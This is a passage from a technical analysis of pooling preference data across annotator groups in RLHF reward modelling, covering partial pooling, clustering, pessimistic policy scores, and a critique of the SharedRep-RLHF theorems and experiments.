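Suppose the small group cares whether a response respects a religious rule, and the other nine groups are indifferent to it. Those nine groups may well have judged many pairs that differ on this, so the pooled design matrix can fully cover that direction. But their choices show only that they don't care about the rule, not how much the small group does or which combination of the 50 features expresses what it cares about.

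In terms of the model, the nine groups use two shared directions and only the small group uses the third. The average squared weight on that direction is then at most N_u/N, so ν is at most KN_u/N. In the running example this is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, the value in the table at which the gain disappears. Substituting it into the cost of learning B gives

K(d+U)/(νN) = (d+U)/N_u,

and N cancels out. More comparisons from the other groups raise N but lower ν in the same proportion, so the last row of the table, where ν stays fixed, doesn't apply. The lower bound of Niu and colleagues gives the same answer. With λ_K = 0.01, the term d/(Nλ_K) is 0.5, exactly the rate for fitting the small group alone.

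This is because only the small group's comparisons can determine the third column. Even if the developers know the other two directions exactly, they still have to estimate the group's weights on those two directions and a remainder that could be any vector in the other 48 dimensions. That makes 50 unknown numbers, the same as in a separate fit.

A joint fit may not use the third column for the small group. The loss weights every comparison equally, so the fit uses the column for whatever lowers the total loss most. If the small group's distinctive preference is weak, fitting noise in nine large groups can lower the total more than representing that preference. The developers would then see a low overall loss even though the model omits the preference.

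Most of the error comes from estimating the direction rather than its strength. If the developers know in advance which features express the value, for example because members of the group told them, they can set the third column themselves. They then only need the small group's comparisons to estimate one more weight, which gives an error of 1/100 = 0.01 instead of 48/100 = 0.48.

Leaving the value out can also be reasonable if it contributes little to the group's reward. With K = 2, the model cannot represent the remainder, and the remainder's squared length becomes an error that no amount of data removes. If the remainder is short, this error may be smaller than the error from estimating 48 numbers with 100 comparisons. Real groups probably have remainders of this kind, because there is no reason for their rewards to lie exactly in a common subspace. Niu and colleagues mention two lines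 of work that allow for this, one with a bounded offset for each group and one with a slightly different subspace for each. Both assume that every group has at least a constant times d observations, so they are least useful for the groups with the fewest comparisons.

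## Pooling without shared directions

Developers can also pool data without assuming that groups share reward directions. They can assume that every group's parameter is close to a common one, that it differs from the common one in only a few features, or that the groups form a few clusters with similar preferences. Pooling under any of these assumptions reduces sampling error in a small group's reward estimate, but it can add bias because the other people whose data is used may have different preferences.

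### The trade on one pair of responses

Suppose the small group prefers response A to response B with probability 0.70. Its reward gap equals the log-odds of choosing A, log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If the group judges this pair 100 times, its estimated log-odds have a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.70 × 0.30), about 0.22, and a mean squared error of about 0.048. The majority has judged the pair so often that the sampling error in its log-odds is negligible.

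Borrowing the majority's value for the small group removes the sampling error but adds a bias b, the difference between the two groups' log-odds. The mean squared error becomes b², so borrowing helps only if b is less than 0.22, which requires the majority to prefer A with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. At 0.60, b is 0.44 and borrowing quadruples the mean squared error, although the majority's value still ranks A above B.

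The developers can also mix the two values, giving weight ω to the group's own estimate and 1 − ω to the majority's. If V is the sampling variance of the group's estimate, the error of the mix is ω²V + (1 − ω)²b², which is smallest at ω = b²/(b² + V).

| Majority's probability of choosing A | b | Error with the majority's value | Best ω | Error with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 0.007 |
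| 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.052 | 0.52 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.195 | 0.80 | 0.038 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.718 | 0.94 | 0.045 |
| 0.30 | 1.69 | 2.872 | 0.98 | 0.047 |

The best mix always has a lower error than the small group's own estimate, even when the majority has the opposite preference. But choosing that mix requires knowing b, and developers who knew b would already know the small group's log-odds.

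How much disagreement is tolerable depends on the small group's sample size. With 20 comparisons from that group, borrowing the majority's value would help down to a majority probability of 0.59. With 400, it would help only down to 0.68. More data from the majority would make no difference, because the bias would stay the same. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on this kind of bias for a single reward model. The bound depends on how distinctive a group's preferences are and on its share of the feedback, but not on the number of comparisons.

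### A common parameter plus a deviation

Partial pooling replaces the unknown b with a typical value that developers estimate from all the groups. A hierarchical Bradley-Terry model does this by writing each group's reward parameter as

θ_u = μ + η_u,

where μ is common to everyone and the entries of the deviation η_u are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The groups' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model as before.

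For a single number, such as the log-odds on one pair, the weight follows in two lines. Given the group's own estimate θ̂_u, the most probable value of θ_u minimises

(θ̂_u − θ_u)²/(2V) + (θ_u − μ)²/(2τ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ωθ̂_u + (1 − ω)μ, with

ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

This is the best mix from the table, with τ² in place of b². If τ = 0, every group gets the common value, which is complete pooling. As τ grows, each group's estimate approaches its separate fit.

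With d features, the fit minimises the total logistic loss plus Σ_u ‖η_u‖²/(2τ²). This is a ridge penalty that pulls each group towards μ instead of towards zero, again most strongly where the group has little data. The resulting squared error is of order

d/N + min{dτ², d/N_u},

where dτ² is the typical squared distance between a group's parameter and μ. Data from other groups reduces only d/N. In the running example, a separate fit has an error of 0.5, so partial pooling brings a large gain only if dτ² is well below 0.5.

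*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a dataset of clinicians' judgements on mental healthcare. It uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with parameters for individual annotators in order to keep the differences between them without overfitting a separate model to each question.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the same weight to 1,394 raters in PRISM. A shared reward model stays fixed, and each rater gets a slope and an offset that convert its rewards into that person's scores from 0 to 100. On held-out ratings, the root-mean-square error is 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everybody, 23.7 with separate fits and 23.3 with partial pooling, so most of the gain comes from fitting raters separately rather than from shrinkage. A positive slope can't change the order of two responses, and the share of pairs ranked correctly is the same with individual fits as with the common one.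 The experiment therefore shows that partial pooling can correct for how people use a rating scale, but not that it can recover their preferences.

### Estimating how much groups differ

Developers have to estimate τ² from the groups themselves. The usual method is to take the variance of the groups' estimates, subtract the average sampling variance, and replace a negative result with zero. With U groups, the variance of their estimates has a relative standard error of about √(2/(U − 1)).

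For Raj's 1,394 raters, that is about 4 per cent. Even in that case, the results from a second standard method differed by 3.5 per cent for the slopes and 11.1 per cent for the offsets.

The running example has only nine large groups from which to estimate τ². Even if they supplied unlimited comparisons, making their log-odds on the pair exact, the estimate would fall between 0.27 and 2.2 times the true value in 95 per cent of cases. If the right weight for the small group is 0.5, the estimated weight would then fall between 0.21 and 0.69. Adding more large groups would narrow that range.

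A noisy estimate of τ² can also make the method pool too much. With ten equally large groups and a true τ² equal to the sampling variance, the method estimates τ² as zero in 12 per cent of datasets and pools completely, although the right weight is 0.5. With three groups, this happens in 39 per cent of datasets.

Assuming the same τ² for all 50 features gives a much more precise estimate, because every feature then provides evidence about it. With nine groups, the relative standard error falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. But the groups may disagree strongly about some features and hardly at all about others, and a single τ² cannot represent both.

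The model also assumes that the small group's deviation comes from the same distribution as the large groups' deviations. If the nine large groups agree closely, the estimated τ² is small, and the small group gets almost the same reward as everyone else, even if its members want something quite different.

### Lower average error, higher error for an unusual group

Even with the correct τ², partial pooling can increase the error for a group that is far from the others. If τ² = V, then ω = 0.5 and shrinkage halves the squared error averaged over groups. But for a group at distance b from the common value, the squared error is V/4 + b²/4, which is larger than V, the error without pooling, once b exceeds 1.73 standard errors.

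The next table also gives the coverage rates of two intervals that are meant to contain the truth 95 per cent of the time. The ordinary interval is the shrunken estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error, ω√V. The Bayesian interval replaces ω√V with √(ωV), which allows for the typical bias.

| Distance from the common value, in standard errors | Squared error relative to a separate fit | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Coverage of the Bayesian interval |
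|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 83% | 96% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 48% | 78% |
| 3 | 2.50 | 15% | 41% |

A small group at 0.70 with a common value of 0.60 falls almost exactly in the row for 2. Shrinking its estimate halves the standard error but adds a bias of about one standard error of the original estimate. The ordinary interval doesn't account for this bias, so it excludes the true value more than half the time.

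Averaged over all groups, the Bayesian interval has 95 per cent coverage if the model is right, while the ordinary interval has only 83 per cent. But coverage for one particular group can still be 41 per cent, and a developer who wants to protect a minority needs an interval that works for that group.

Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, discuss the same problem for the James-Stein estimator, a classical method that shrinks several estimates towards their mean. With at least four equally precise, normally distributed estimates, the method has a lower expected total squared error than separate estimation, whatever the true values are. If ten groups have the same true value, the expected total falls from 10V to 3V. But this guarantee covers only the total, and Duan and Wang point out that the estimator does much worse than separate estimation for values far from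 the rest. In Raj's data, partial pooling predicted better than a separate fit for 77.3 per cent of raters, but not for the others, more than 300 people.

### Limiting how far pooling can move an estimate

Duan and Wang propose a method that limits this harm. It fits all the group parameters and a common centre μ by minimising

Σ_u N_u·(ℓ_u(θ_u) + κ_u‖θ_u − μ‖), with κ_u = c√(d/N_u),

where ℓ_u is the average logistic loss over group u's comparisons. The difference from the hierarchical model is that the distance in the penalty isn't squared. A squared penalty pulls harder on a group the further it is from the centre, whereas this one always pulls with the same strength, κ_u. If the group's loss has curvature of at least h in every direction near its minimum, the estimate moves by at most about κ_u/h from the separate fit. When a group is close enough to the centre, the penalty makes the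 two exactly equal.

For a single pair, the method moves the group's own log-odds towards the centre by at most a fixed amount. If that amount is one standard error, and the centre is at a probability of 0.30 while the small group is at 0.70, the squared error is about 2V, or 0.095. Partial pooling with a weight of 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.73.

The main theorem assumes U groups with n comparisons each. All but a fraction ε of them lie within distance b of some centre, and the rest can be anywhere. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error averaged over groups is of order

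d/N + min{b², d/n} + εd/n.

The term d/N is the error of complete pooling when all groups agree. The middle term is the error added by differences between the groups, and it never exceeds the rate for a separate fit. The last term is the error added by not knowing which groups are the outliers. An outlier's own error is of order d/n, as in a separate fit. The method does not need b or ε as an input, and Duan and Wang show that for normally distributed data, no method could improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

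The guarantee is much weaker in actual numbers. In their theorem for single normal means, with ten groups and 95 per cent confidence, the limit on how far an estimate can move is about 19.5 standard errors. The theorem therefore allows an outlier to have a squared error hundreds of times that of a separate fit. They recommend choosing c by cross-validation instead, but all groups share the same c, so one small group has little influence on it.

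The theorem covers logistic regression, but it requires n to be larger than a constant times d·log n·log U. Even if that constant were 1, the threshold would be about 530 when n = 100, d = 50 and U = 10, so a group with 100 comparisons would have too few. The guaranteed limit on movement, κ_u/h, is also loose where the data are thin. In the earlier example, the curvature for formality is one hundredth of the curvature for length, which makes the limit a hundred times looser than the data on length alone would allow.

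Duan and Wang tested the method on recordings from 30 people who carried a smartphone with motion sensors. Each person was a group, and the task was to distinguish sitting from five other activities using 101 variables. Each person had 225 to 328 training examples. Separate fits misclassified 1.95 per cent of the test examples. Complete pooling raised this to 3.48 per cent, while the new method's limited pooling lowered it to 1.12 per cent. Since everyone supplied about the same amount of data, the test provides little evidence about a group with a tenth as much as the others.

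Developers also can't measure the improvement from their data. For a single mean, any estimate of b has an error of about one standard error of a separate fit, which is enough to move the bound from its lowest value to its highest. So even if the method reduced the small group's error, that alone wouldn't justify a smaller confidence set.

### A deviation in only a few features

A group may agree with everyone else except on a few things. Developers can then fit μ to the pooled data, hold it fixed, and choose the deviation η that minimises

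ℓ_u(μ + η) + κ·(|η₁| + … + |η_d|).

The absolute values set small entries of η to exactly zero. If the features vary independently, the fit approximately moves the group's own estimate of each deviation towards zero by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is closer to zero than that amount. Duan and Wang note that statisticians have used the same idea to combine a small, high-quality dataset with a cheaper one that may follow a different distribution.

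The threshold has to be high enough to remove most of the noise. The largest of d independent noise terms is usually below √(2 log d) standard errors, which is 2.8 for d = 50. With that threshold, a feature on which the group agrees with everyone costs almost nothing. A feature with a large true deviation costs its sampling variance plus the square of the threshold. If m features differ, the squared error is therefore of order

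d/N + m(1 + 2 log d)/N_u.

In the running example, the second term is 0.09 when one feature differs, 0.26 when three do, and 0.53 when six do. The last figure is slightly more than the 0.5 from a separate fit. The term includes a logarithm because the developers have to find which features differ. If they knew in advance, it would be m/N_u.

This method can do worse than a separate fit when the small group deviates moderately in many weights. Suppose preferences are weak and the group's 100 pairs differ by about one unit in every feature. Each weight then has a standard error of about 0.2, and the threshold is 0.56. If the group differs from everyone else by 0.25 in all 50 weights, the fit drops almost all of these deviations and has a squared error of about 3, compared with 2 for a separate fit under the classical approximation.

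The method also depends on how the features represent a preference. Rotating the feature space can turn a deviation in one feature into a deviation in all of them, though it leaves ridge penalties and shared directions essentially unchanged. Formality might be a single feature in a hand-made list, but it is probably spread over many features in the last layer of a language model. The assumption of a sparse deviation would then fail even if the group differed from others only on formality.

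### Clusters of like-minded groups

Alternatively, each group may have one of K types of reward. If developers know which groups belong together, they can fit one parameter to each cluster. The squared error is then of order d/N_c, where N_c is the number of comparisons in the cluster, plus the squared distance between the group's own parameter and the cluster's.

If the small group in the running example belongs in a cluster with two large ones, the cluster has 2,300 comparisons, and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.022. If it has a cluster to itself, the error stays at 0.5. Putting it in the wrong cluster adds a bias that more data cannot remove, just as complete pooling does.

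Usually the developers have to infer the clusters from the comparisons. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes clustering as a compromise between a reward model for each person, which is impractical, and a single model for everyone. Duan and Wang prove that a version of their method with K centres can recover all the cluster memberships and reach an average squared error of order Kd/N, almost the error they would get if the memberships were known. But their theorem requires the centres to be well separated and every cluster to contain a substantial share of the groups, which rules out many cases where a minority needs help.

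When preferences differ only moderately, it is hard to identify the right cluster. Suppose one cluster is known to choose A over B with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.60. A group from the first cluster that judges this pair 100 times will look more like the second in about 16 per cent of datasets. For an individual with 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, this happens about a third of the time. Comparisons on other pairs help only if the clusters disagree about those pairs too.

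MaxMin-RLHF calls its clustering procedure expectation-maximisation, but it uses a simplified form. The standard algorithm can split an annotator across several clusters in proportion to how probable each one is, whereas MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator entirely to the best-fitting cluster. It also ignores cluster sizes, so an annotator whose choices fit two clusters equally well is no more likely to be assigned to the larger one.

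This is a particular problem for small groups. Suppose 950 annotators choose A with probability 0.70 and 50 choose it with probability 0.30, each makes 19 comparisons, and the algorithm starts with the correct probabilities. If we track the expected number of people in each cluster, about 31 members of the majority join the minority's cluster in the first round because their choices happen to resemble the minority's. Refitting moves that cluster's probability from 0.30 to 0.35, and the algorithm then assigns more of the majority to it. When the assignments stop changing, the cluster contains about 80 people from the majority and 49 from the minority.

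The minority's estimated probability is then 0.42 instead of 0.30, and the majority's is 0.72 instead of 0.70. In log-odds, the errors are 0.53 and 0.09. About 8 per cent of the majority are in the wrong cluster, but they outnumber the whole minority. Recruiting more annotators in the same proportions would not remove this bias. More comparisons per person would reduce it, because fewer people would be in the wrong cluster. The standard algorithm would also avoid it if the model were correct and there were many annotators.

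Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on 60 simulated annotators, 30 from each of two groups with very different preferences. After the fourth round, every annotator was in the correct cluster. This shows that the procedure can work under favourable conditions, but because the groups were equal in size, the test did not include the imbalance that causes problems for small groups.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar procedure, which first learns a shared representation and then clusters people by their rewards. Its theorem bounds how far the resulting policies fall short of the best policy for each person, totaled over all people. Adding clusters increases the part of the bound that comes from sampling error and reduces the part that comes from grouping people who differ. The sum of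 these parts is under a fourth root, so when sampling error dominates, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many comparisons from each person. Because the bound is on the total, a few people could still have a large shortfall.

Confidence sets are also harder to construct when group memberships are unknown. A set computed for one clustering is valid only if that clustering is right, and Park and colleagues point out that a cautious method would need a set for every possible clustering. They instead train each cluster's policy on its estimated reward without a confidence set. As a result, their theorem has to assume good data coverage for every policy that the training might produce.

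## How reward error reaches the policy

Park and colleagues need this assumption because policy training searches for responses with a high estimated reward. A response can have a high estimate because people like it, or because the comparisons provide little information about it and the error is positive. Training can't distinguish these cases, so it tends to favour responses whose rewards are overestimated. Zhu and colleagues connect this to Leo Gao and coauthors' observation that the true reward first rises during policy training and then falls.

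### Scoring a policy by its lowest plausible reward

Developers usually guard against reward error with pessimism. They score each policy by its lowest average reward under any parameter in the confidence set, then choose the policy with the highest score.

Let φ̄_π be the average features of policy π's responses, so that its average reward for group u is ⟨θ_u, φ̄_π⟩. Zhu and colleagues subtract a fixed reference vector v, such as the features of a familiar response, and score the difference a = φ̄_π − v. Every parameter in the set is the estimate θ̂_u plus some error e whose length, measured with Σ_u + λI, is at most R. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this error can lower the score by at most R times the length of a in the inverse matrix, and some e on the boundary of the set does exactly that. The pessimistic score is therefore

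⟨θ̂_u, a⟩ − R·‖a‖_{(Σ_u+λI)⁻¹}.

If part of the ellipsoid lies outside the norm limit, the formula may give a value below the true minimum, which only makes the estimate more conservative.

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest score, π* the best policy for the group, and J_u the average true reward. If the set contains the true parameter, the advantage of π̂ over the reference is at least its score, which is at least the score of π*. Two parameters in the set are at most 2R apart, so the score of π* is at most 2R‖φ̄_{π*} − v‖ below its true advantage. Together, these steps give

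J_u(π*) − J_u(π̂) ≤ 2R·‖φ̄_{π*} − v‖_{(Σ_u+λI)⁻¹}.

The data need to cover only the responses of the best policy, not those of every policy that training might produce. If they don't cover the best policy, the same bound holds with any other policy in its place.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that maximises the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when the data cover the best policy to a given degree.

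### When the set is too narrow

The guarantee depends on the set containing the truth. In the running example, suppose a quarter of each group's pairs differ only in formality, by one unit, so the small group made 25 such comparisons. Its members choose the more formal response with probability 0.40, but by chance they chose it in 14 of the 25. The estimated weight on formality is then log(14/11) = 0.24, but the true weight is −0.41. Let K = 10, so that the joint fit gives the same estimate as a separate fit.

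The policy must choose between a plain reference response, which scores 0, and a response one unit more formal. The table uses the ordinary 95 per cent interval instead of the looser theoretical bound, and makes that interval a tenth as wide for the claimed set.

| Confidence set | Half-width | Score of the formal response | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the group's own comparisons | 0.78 | −0.54 | Plain |
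| With the claimed gain from pooling | 0.078 | 0.16 | Formal |

In about 15 per cent of repeated datasets, the policy with the claimed set chooses the response that the group dislikes, exactly as often as with no penalty. With the wider set, this happens in about 0.1 per cent of datasets.

Pessimism can also make the policy miss a response that the group prefers. If the group instead preferred the formal response with probability 0.60, the policy would choose it in only 15 per cent of datasets using the wider set, compared with 85 per cent using the narrow one. With so few comparisons, a cautious policy usually stays with the reference response.

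The choice of v can therefore affect which policy has the highest pessimistic score. It doesn't affect which policy is best, because subtracting v changes every policy's true value by the same amount. If the formal response were the reference, the plain one would score −0.24 − 0.78 = −1.02, and the wider set would also lead to the formal response. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. For a small group, a response that its members are known to accept might be safer.

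### Directions that no comparison informs

A narrow set doesn't help if the policy's responses differ from the reference in ways that no pair tested. Suppose a has a component of size c along a direction in which the pooled design matrix Σ has eigenvalue zero. With λ = 1/N, its length in the inverse matrix is at least c/√λ = c√N. The claimed radius is r/√N, where r is the constant from the case of complete pooling. Their product is

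(r/√N) · c√N = cr,

so the penalty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With reward gaps of at most 2 and the constants from the per-group derivation, r is at least about 85. A component of only 0.03 then costs about 2.5, more than the largest possible reward gap.

Mukherjee and colleagues omit the reference vector to simplify the presentation and state that their results remain valid with it. But omitting it can add a penalty for uncertainty in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between responses. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), so comparisons between them give information only about the second feature. With N comparisons and no reference, the lengths are about √(N+1) and √N. The guarantee never improves as N grows, and at N = 10,000 the two penalties differ by only 0.005 times the radius, so pessimism has almost no influence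 on the choice. With (1, 0) as the reference, the lengths are about 1 and 0, and the penalties fully reflect the relevant uncertainty.

After their first theorem about policies, Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the length stays bounded even in the worst case. Let L be the maximum length of a feature vector and s_min the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Both versions of the paper give the upper limit as L√(s_min + λ), but the square root belongs in the denominator:

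L/√(s_min + λ).

With L = 1, s_min = 0 and λ = 1/10,000, the printed formula gives 0.01 and the correct one gives 100. The length stays bounded if s_min stays above some positive number, but that is an assumption about the data and doesn't cover the worst case.

For a small group, it also matters whose comparisons provide the coverage. Suppose the eigenvalue for formality is 1 in Σ but 0.01 in Σ_u. Replacing the group's own set with the claimed one makes both the radius and the length for a difference in formality ten times smaller, so the penalty falls by a factor of 100. This reduction is unjustified if the other groups' choices give no information about the small group's preferences on formality.

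The same length can guide data collection. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators about the pair whose feature difference is longest when measured with the inverse design matrix, because the existing data provide the least information about that pair. To help a small group, developers would have to measure length with Σ_u and ask that group's members.

When the reward model is a full neural network, developers usually can't compute the penalty exactly. Zhu and colleagues argue that the standard penalty for drift from the starting model has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. But the drift penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is no stronger for a group with 100 comparisons than for one with 1,100.

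### The same penalty for every group

The algorithm in SharedRep-RLHF has the same limitation. It trains the policy as MaxMin-RLHF does, but also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each group's result. Mukherjee and colleagues compute this penalty from the pooled matrix and the claimed radius, neither of which depends on the group. So the penalty can make the policy more cautious overall, but it can't change which group has the lowest result.

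Suppose a policy has an estimated reward of 0.5 for a large group and 0.6 for the small one. Subtracting a common penalty of 0.1 leaves 0.4 and 0.5, so training focuses on the large group, which has the lower result. If each penalty were computed from the group's own data and the design matrices matched, the small group's penalty would be about 3.3 times the large group's. With the large group's penalty still at 0.1, the results would be 0.4 and 0.27, and training would focus on the small group.

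### The claimed advantage over separate fits

Theorem 3.4 in the preprint, which is Theorem 1 in the AAAI version, compares two pessimistic policies for the same group. One uses the group's separate fit (MM, for MaxMin-RLHF) and the other uses the joint fit (SR). Let SubOpt_u be a policy's loss relative to the best policy for group u. If the two policies differ, Mukherjee and colleagues claim that with probability at least 1 − α

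SubOpt_u(MM) − SubOpt_u(SR) ≥ ρ_min·ξ_u − 2η·κ.

Here ρ_min is the probability of the rarest prompt, η is the claimed radius, and κ is the average length of the separate-fit policy's features in the inverse pooled matrix. The quantity ξ_u is meant to be a minimum reward gap:

ξ_u = inf over (B, w) of max over prompts x of min over y ≠ y' of |⟨φ(x,y) − φ(x,y'), Bw⟩|.

If ξ_u were positive and κ bounded, the joint fit would be better by a fixed amount once N was large enough.

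The proof uses the disputed lemma (3.3) twice. It assumes that the joint-fit policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic score, and it uses the claimed radius to bound the error in the other policy's score. Both steps can fail when the set is too narrow.

Separately, no dataset can satisfy the theorem's conditions, because they require ξ_u to be positive and the definition of ξ_u makes it zero. The infimum in that definition covers every matrix B whose columns have norm at most B_max. This includes B = 0, for which all reward gaps are zero. Excluding B = 0 wouldn't be enough, because matrices close to zero give gaps close to zero, so the infimum would still be zero.

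ξ_u would be tiny even if the reward parameter had a minimum length, because its definition covers every pair of possible responses. If a prompt has 1,000 possible responses whose rewards lie within a range of 2, at least two of those rewards are at most about 0.002 apart. The theorem then multiplies this gap by ρ_min, which is at most one in a million if there are a million possible prompts.

The proof also contains an invalid step unrelated to the lemma. Let A₁ be the joint-fit policy's pessimistic score minus the separate-fit policy's, both computed from the joint set. A₁ can't be negative, because the joint-fit policy maximises that score. A₁ is also at least the average reward gap between the two policies' responses, measured at the parameter that gives the joint-fit policy its lowest score. In step (48), Mukherjee and colleagues replace each gap with its absolute value, on the grounds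 that A₁ is positive. But a positive average can include negative gaps. For example, gaps of 3 and −1 on two equally likely prompts average 1, while their absolute values average 2.

Step (48) can fail even with a single prompt. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.2, and another has an estimated reward of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.8. The joint-fit policy chooses the first, with a score of 0.8 against 0.7, so A₁ is 0.1. If the two feature vectors are orthogonal with respect to the inverse matrix, the parameter that lowers the first response's reward to 0.8 leaves the second's at 1.5. The first response's reward minus the second's is then −0.7, and step (48) would require A₁ to be at least 0.7, but it is only 0.1.

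A later step, (54), assumes the policies choose different responses on the prompt with the largest minimum gap, but they may agree there and differ only on a prompt with a much smaller gap.

The formality example shows that the theorem's conclusion can be wrong, as well as its proof. The separate-fit policy chooses the plain response, which is the reference, so κ is zero. With ξ_u = 0, as defined, the theorem would imply that the joint-fit policy is at least as good. But in about 15 per cent of datasets, the joint-fit policy chooses the formal response and loses 0.41, while the separate-fit policy loses nothing. This failure rate exceeds the 5 per cent that a 95 per cent guarantee allows.

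The other theorem about policies (4.2 in the preprint) specifies how many comparisons are supposed to be enough to bring the policy's reward for the worst-off group close to the best possible. It counts only N, and its proof uses the same lemma both to bound the policy's loss and to identify the worst-off group.

### What a valid version would need

A similar theorem does hold under different assumptions. Suppose that for every prompt, group u's best response beats all others by at least g under the group's true reward. Let R be the radius of a valid confidence set for the joint estimate, and suppose that 2R times the length of the best response's features relative to the reference is less than g for every prompt. Then the pessimism guarantee, applied to each prompt, implies that the joint-fit policy always chooses the best response. If the separate-fit policy chooses a different response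 on even one prompt, it loses at least ρ_min·g.

Here the gap involves only the true reward and the best response, so near-ties between other responses don't matter. The data must cover the best responses, but not everything the policy could produce. Constructing a valid set is the difficult part. Park and colleagues state two of the assumptions it would need: that a common representation can express every person's true reward exactly, and that people's weights are diverse. For a small group, the set's radius must also include the error from estimating the group's own weights.

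The simple formula for the joint fit gives a rough estimate of g. In the running example with K = 3 and perfect diversity, the squared error is 0.048 for the joint fit and 0.5 for a separate fit. If the design matrices are the identity and the best response's features are one unit from the reference, 2R is about 0.44 for the joint fit and 1.41 for the separate fit, ignoring constants. Pooling would therefore guarantee the right choice at considerably smaller differences in reward. With unlimited data from the other groups, the threshold would still be 0.35.

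## What the experiments show

These thresholds come from theory, but Mukherjee and colleagues also trained policies with SharedRep-RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF and compared how well the responses suited a minority group. SharedRep-RLHF did better whenever the minority supplied at most 10 per cent of the comparisons. However, most of its advantage on the first task came from a preference that the majority shared, and the experiments don't show that it estimated the minority's reward parameter more precisely.

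### Three tasks with simulated groups

Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the annotators' preferences with formulas, so no human annotators took part. For each task, they wrote one formula to score responses for a majority group and another for a minority group, and they call the results gold scores. They split the data between the groups at random and, in each pair, marked the response with the higher gold score for that group as chosen.

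| Task | Majority's gold score | Minority's gold score | Policy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: continue a film review | Brevity | 70% positive sentiment, 30% brevity | GPT-2 |
| GSM8K: solve a school maths problem | 80% brevity, 20% correctness | 80% Socratic style, 20% correctness | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Anthropic's HH: reply in a dialogue | 70% harmlessness, 30% helpfulness | Helpfulness | TinyLlama-1.1B |

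Other networks supplied the scores for sentiment, Socratic style, helpfulness and harmlessness. Socratic style here means long, step-by-step explanation.

The reward models used features from GPT-2 on IMDb and from GPT-2 large on the other tasks. MaxMin-RLHF had one output per group. SharedRep-RLHF had the extra linear layer, with K = 2 on IMDb and HH and K = 16 on GSM8K. As a benchmark, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a "gold" policy directly on the gold scores. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response scores higher than the gold policy's.

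### Film reviews: mostly a gain in brevity

On IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF had the higher average score for both groups at every minority share. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's numbers and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Minority share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep | Sentiment: MaxMin | Sentiment: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
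| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.652 | 0.684 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.654 | 0.699 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 | 0.737 | 0.714 |
| Gold policy | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.791 | 0.791 |

A single policy serves both groups, so both scores are for the same responses. The majority's score is the brevity score c, and the minority's score m is 0.7 times the sentiment score plus 0.3c. The average sentiment score is therefore (m − 0.3c)/0.7, assuming both formulas normalise length the same way.

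At a minority share of 1 per cent, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score by 0.097. Shorter responses account for 0.3 × (0.693 − 0.445) = 0.074 of this, about three quarters, and more positive sentiment accounts for the rest. Shorter responses explain half of the gain at 5 per cent and almost nine tenths at 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, sentiment got slightly worse, and the minority's score rose only because the responses were shorter.

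The differences in sentiment are also uncertain. If the paper's ± figures are standard errors, the differences are at most about two and a half standard errors, and those at 10 and 20 per cent could easily be noise.

The clearest improvement was in brevity, which a reward model can learn directly from the majority's comparisons. A preference for positive sentiment distinguishes the minority, and only the minority's own comparisons provide evidence of it. A policy as brief as the gold policy, but with the sentiment of the MaxMin-RLHF run at 1 per cent, would have a minority score of 0.711. It would beat SharedRep-RLHF's 0.687 without reflecting any better knowledge of the minority's distinctive preference.

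SharedRep-RLHF also had a higher win rate for the minority, by 0.8 to 7.5 percentage points. Its win rate for the majority was lower at the three smaller minority shares, despite its higher average score. At a minority share of 5 per cent, for example, it was 15.4 per cent, against 34.3 per cent for MaxMin-RLHF. This can happen if one policy's responses vary more in length. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that MaxMin-RLHF's higher majority win rate may reflect a bias towards that group. But at a minority share of 20 per cent, where SharedRep-RLHF has the higher majority win rate, they count it as an advantage.

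### Maths problems: worse with more minority data

The largest reported gain is on GSM8K, at a minority share of 5 per cent.

| Minority share | Minority: MaxMin | Minority: SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin | Majority: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.687 | 0.609 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
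| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |
| Gold policy | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.784 | 0.784 |

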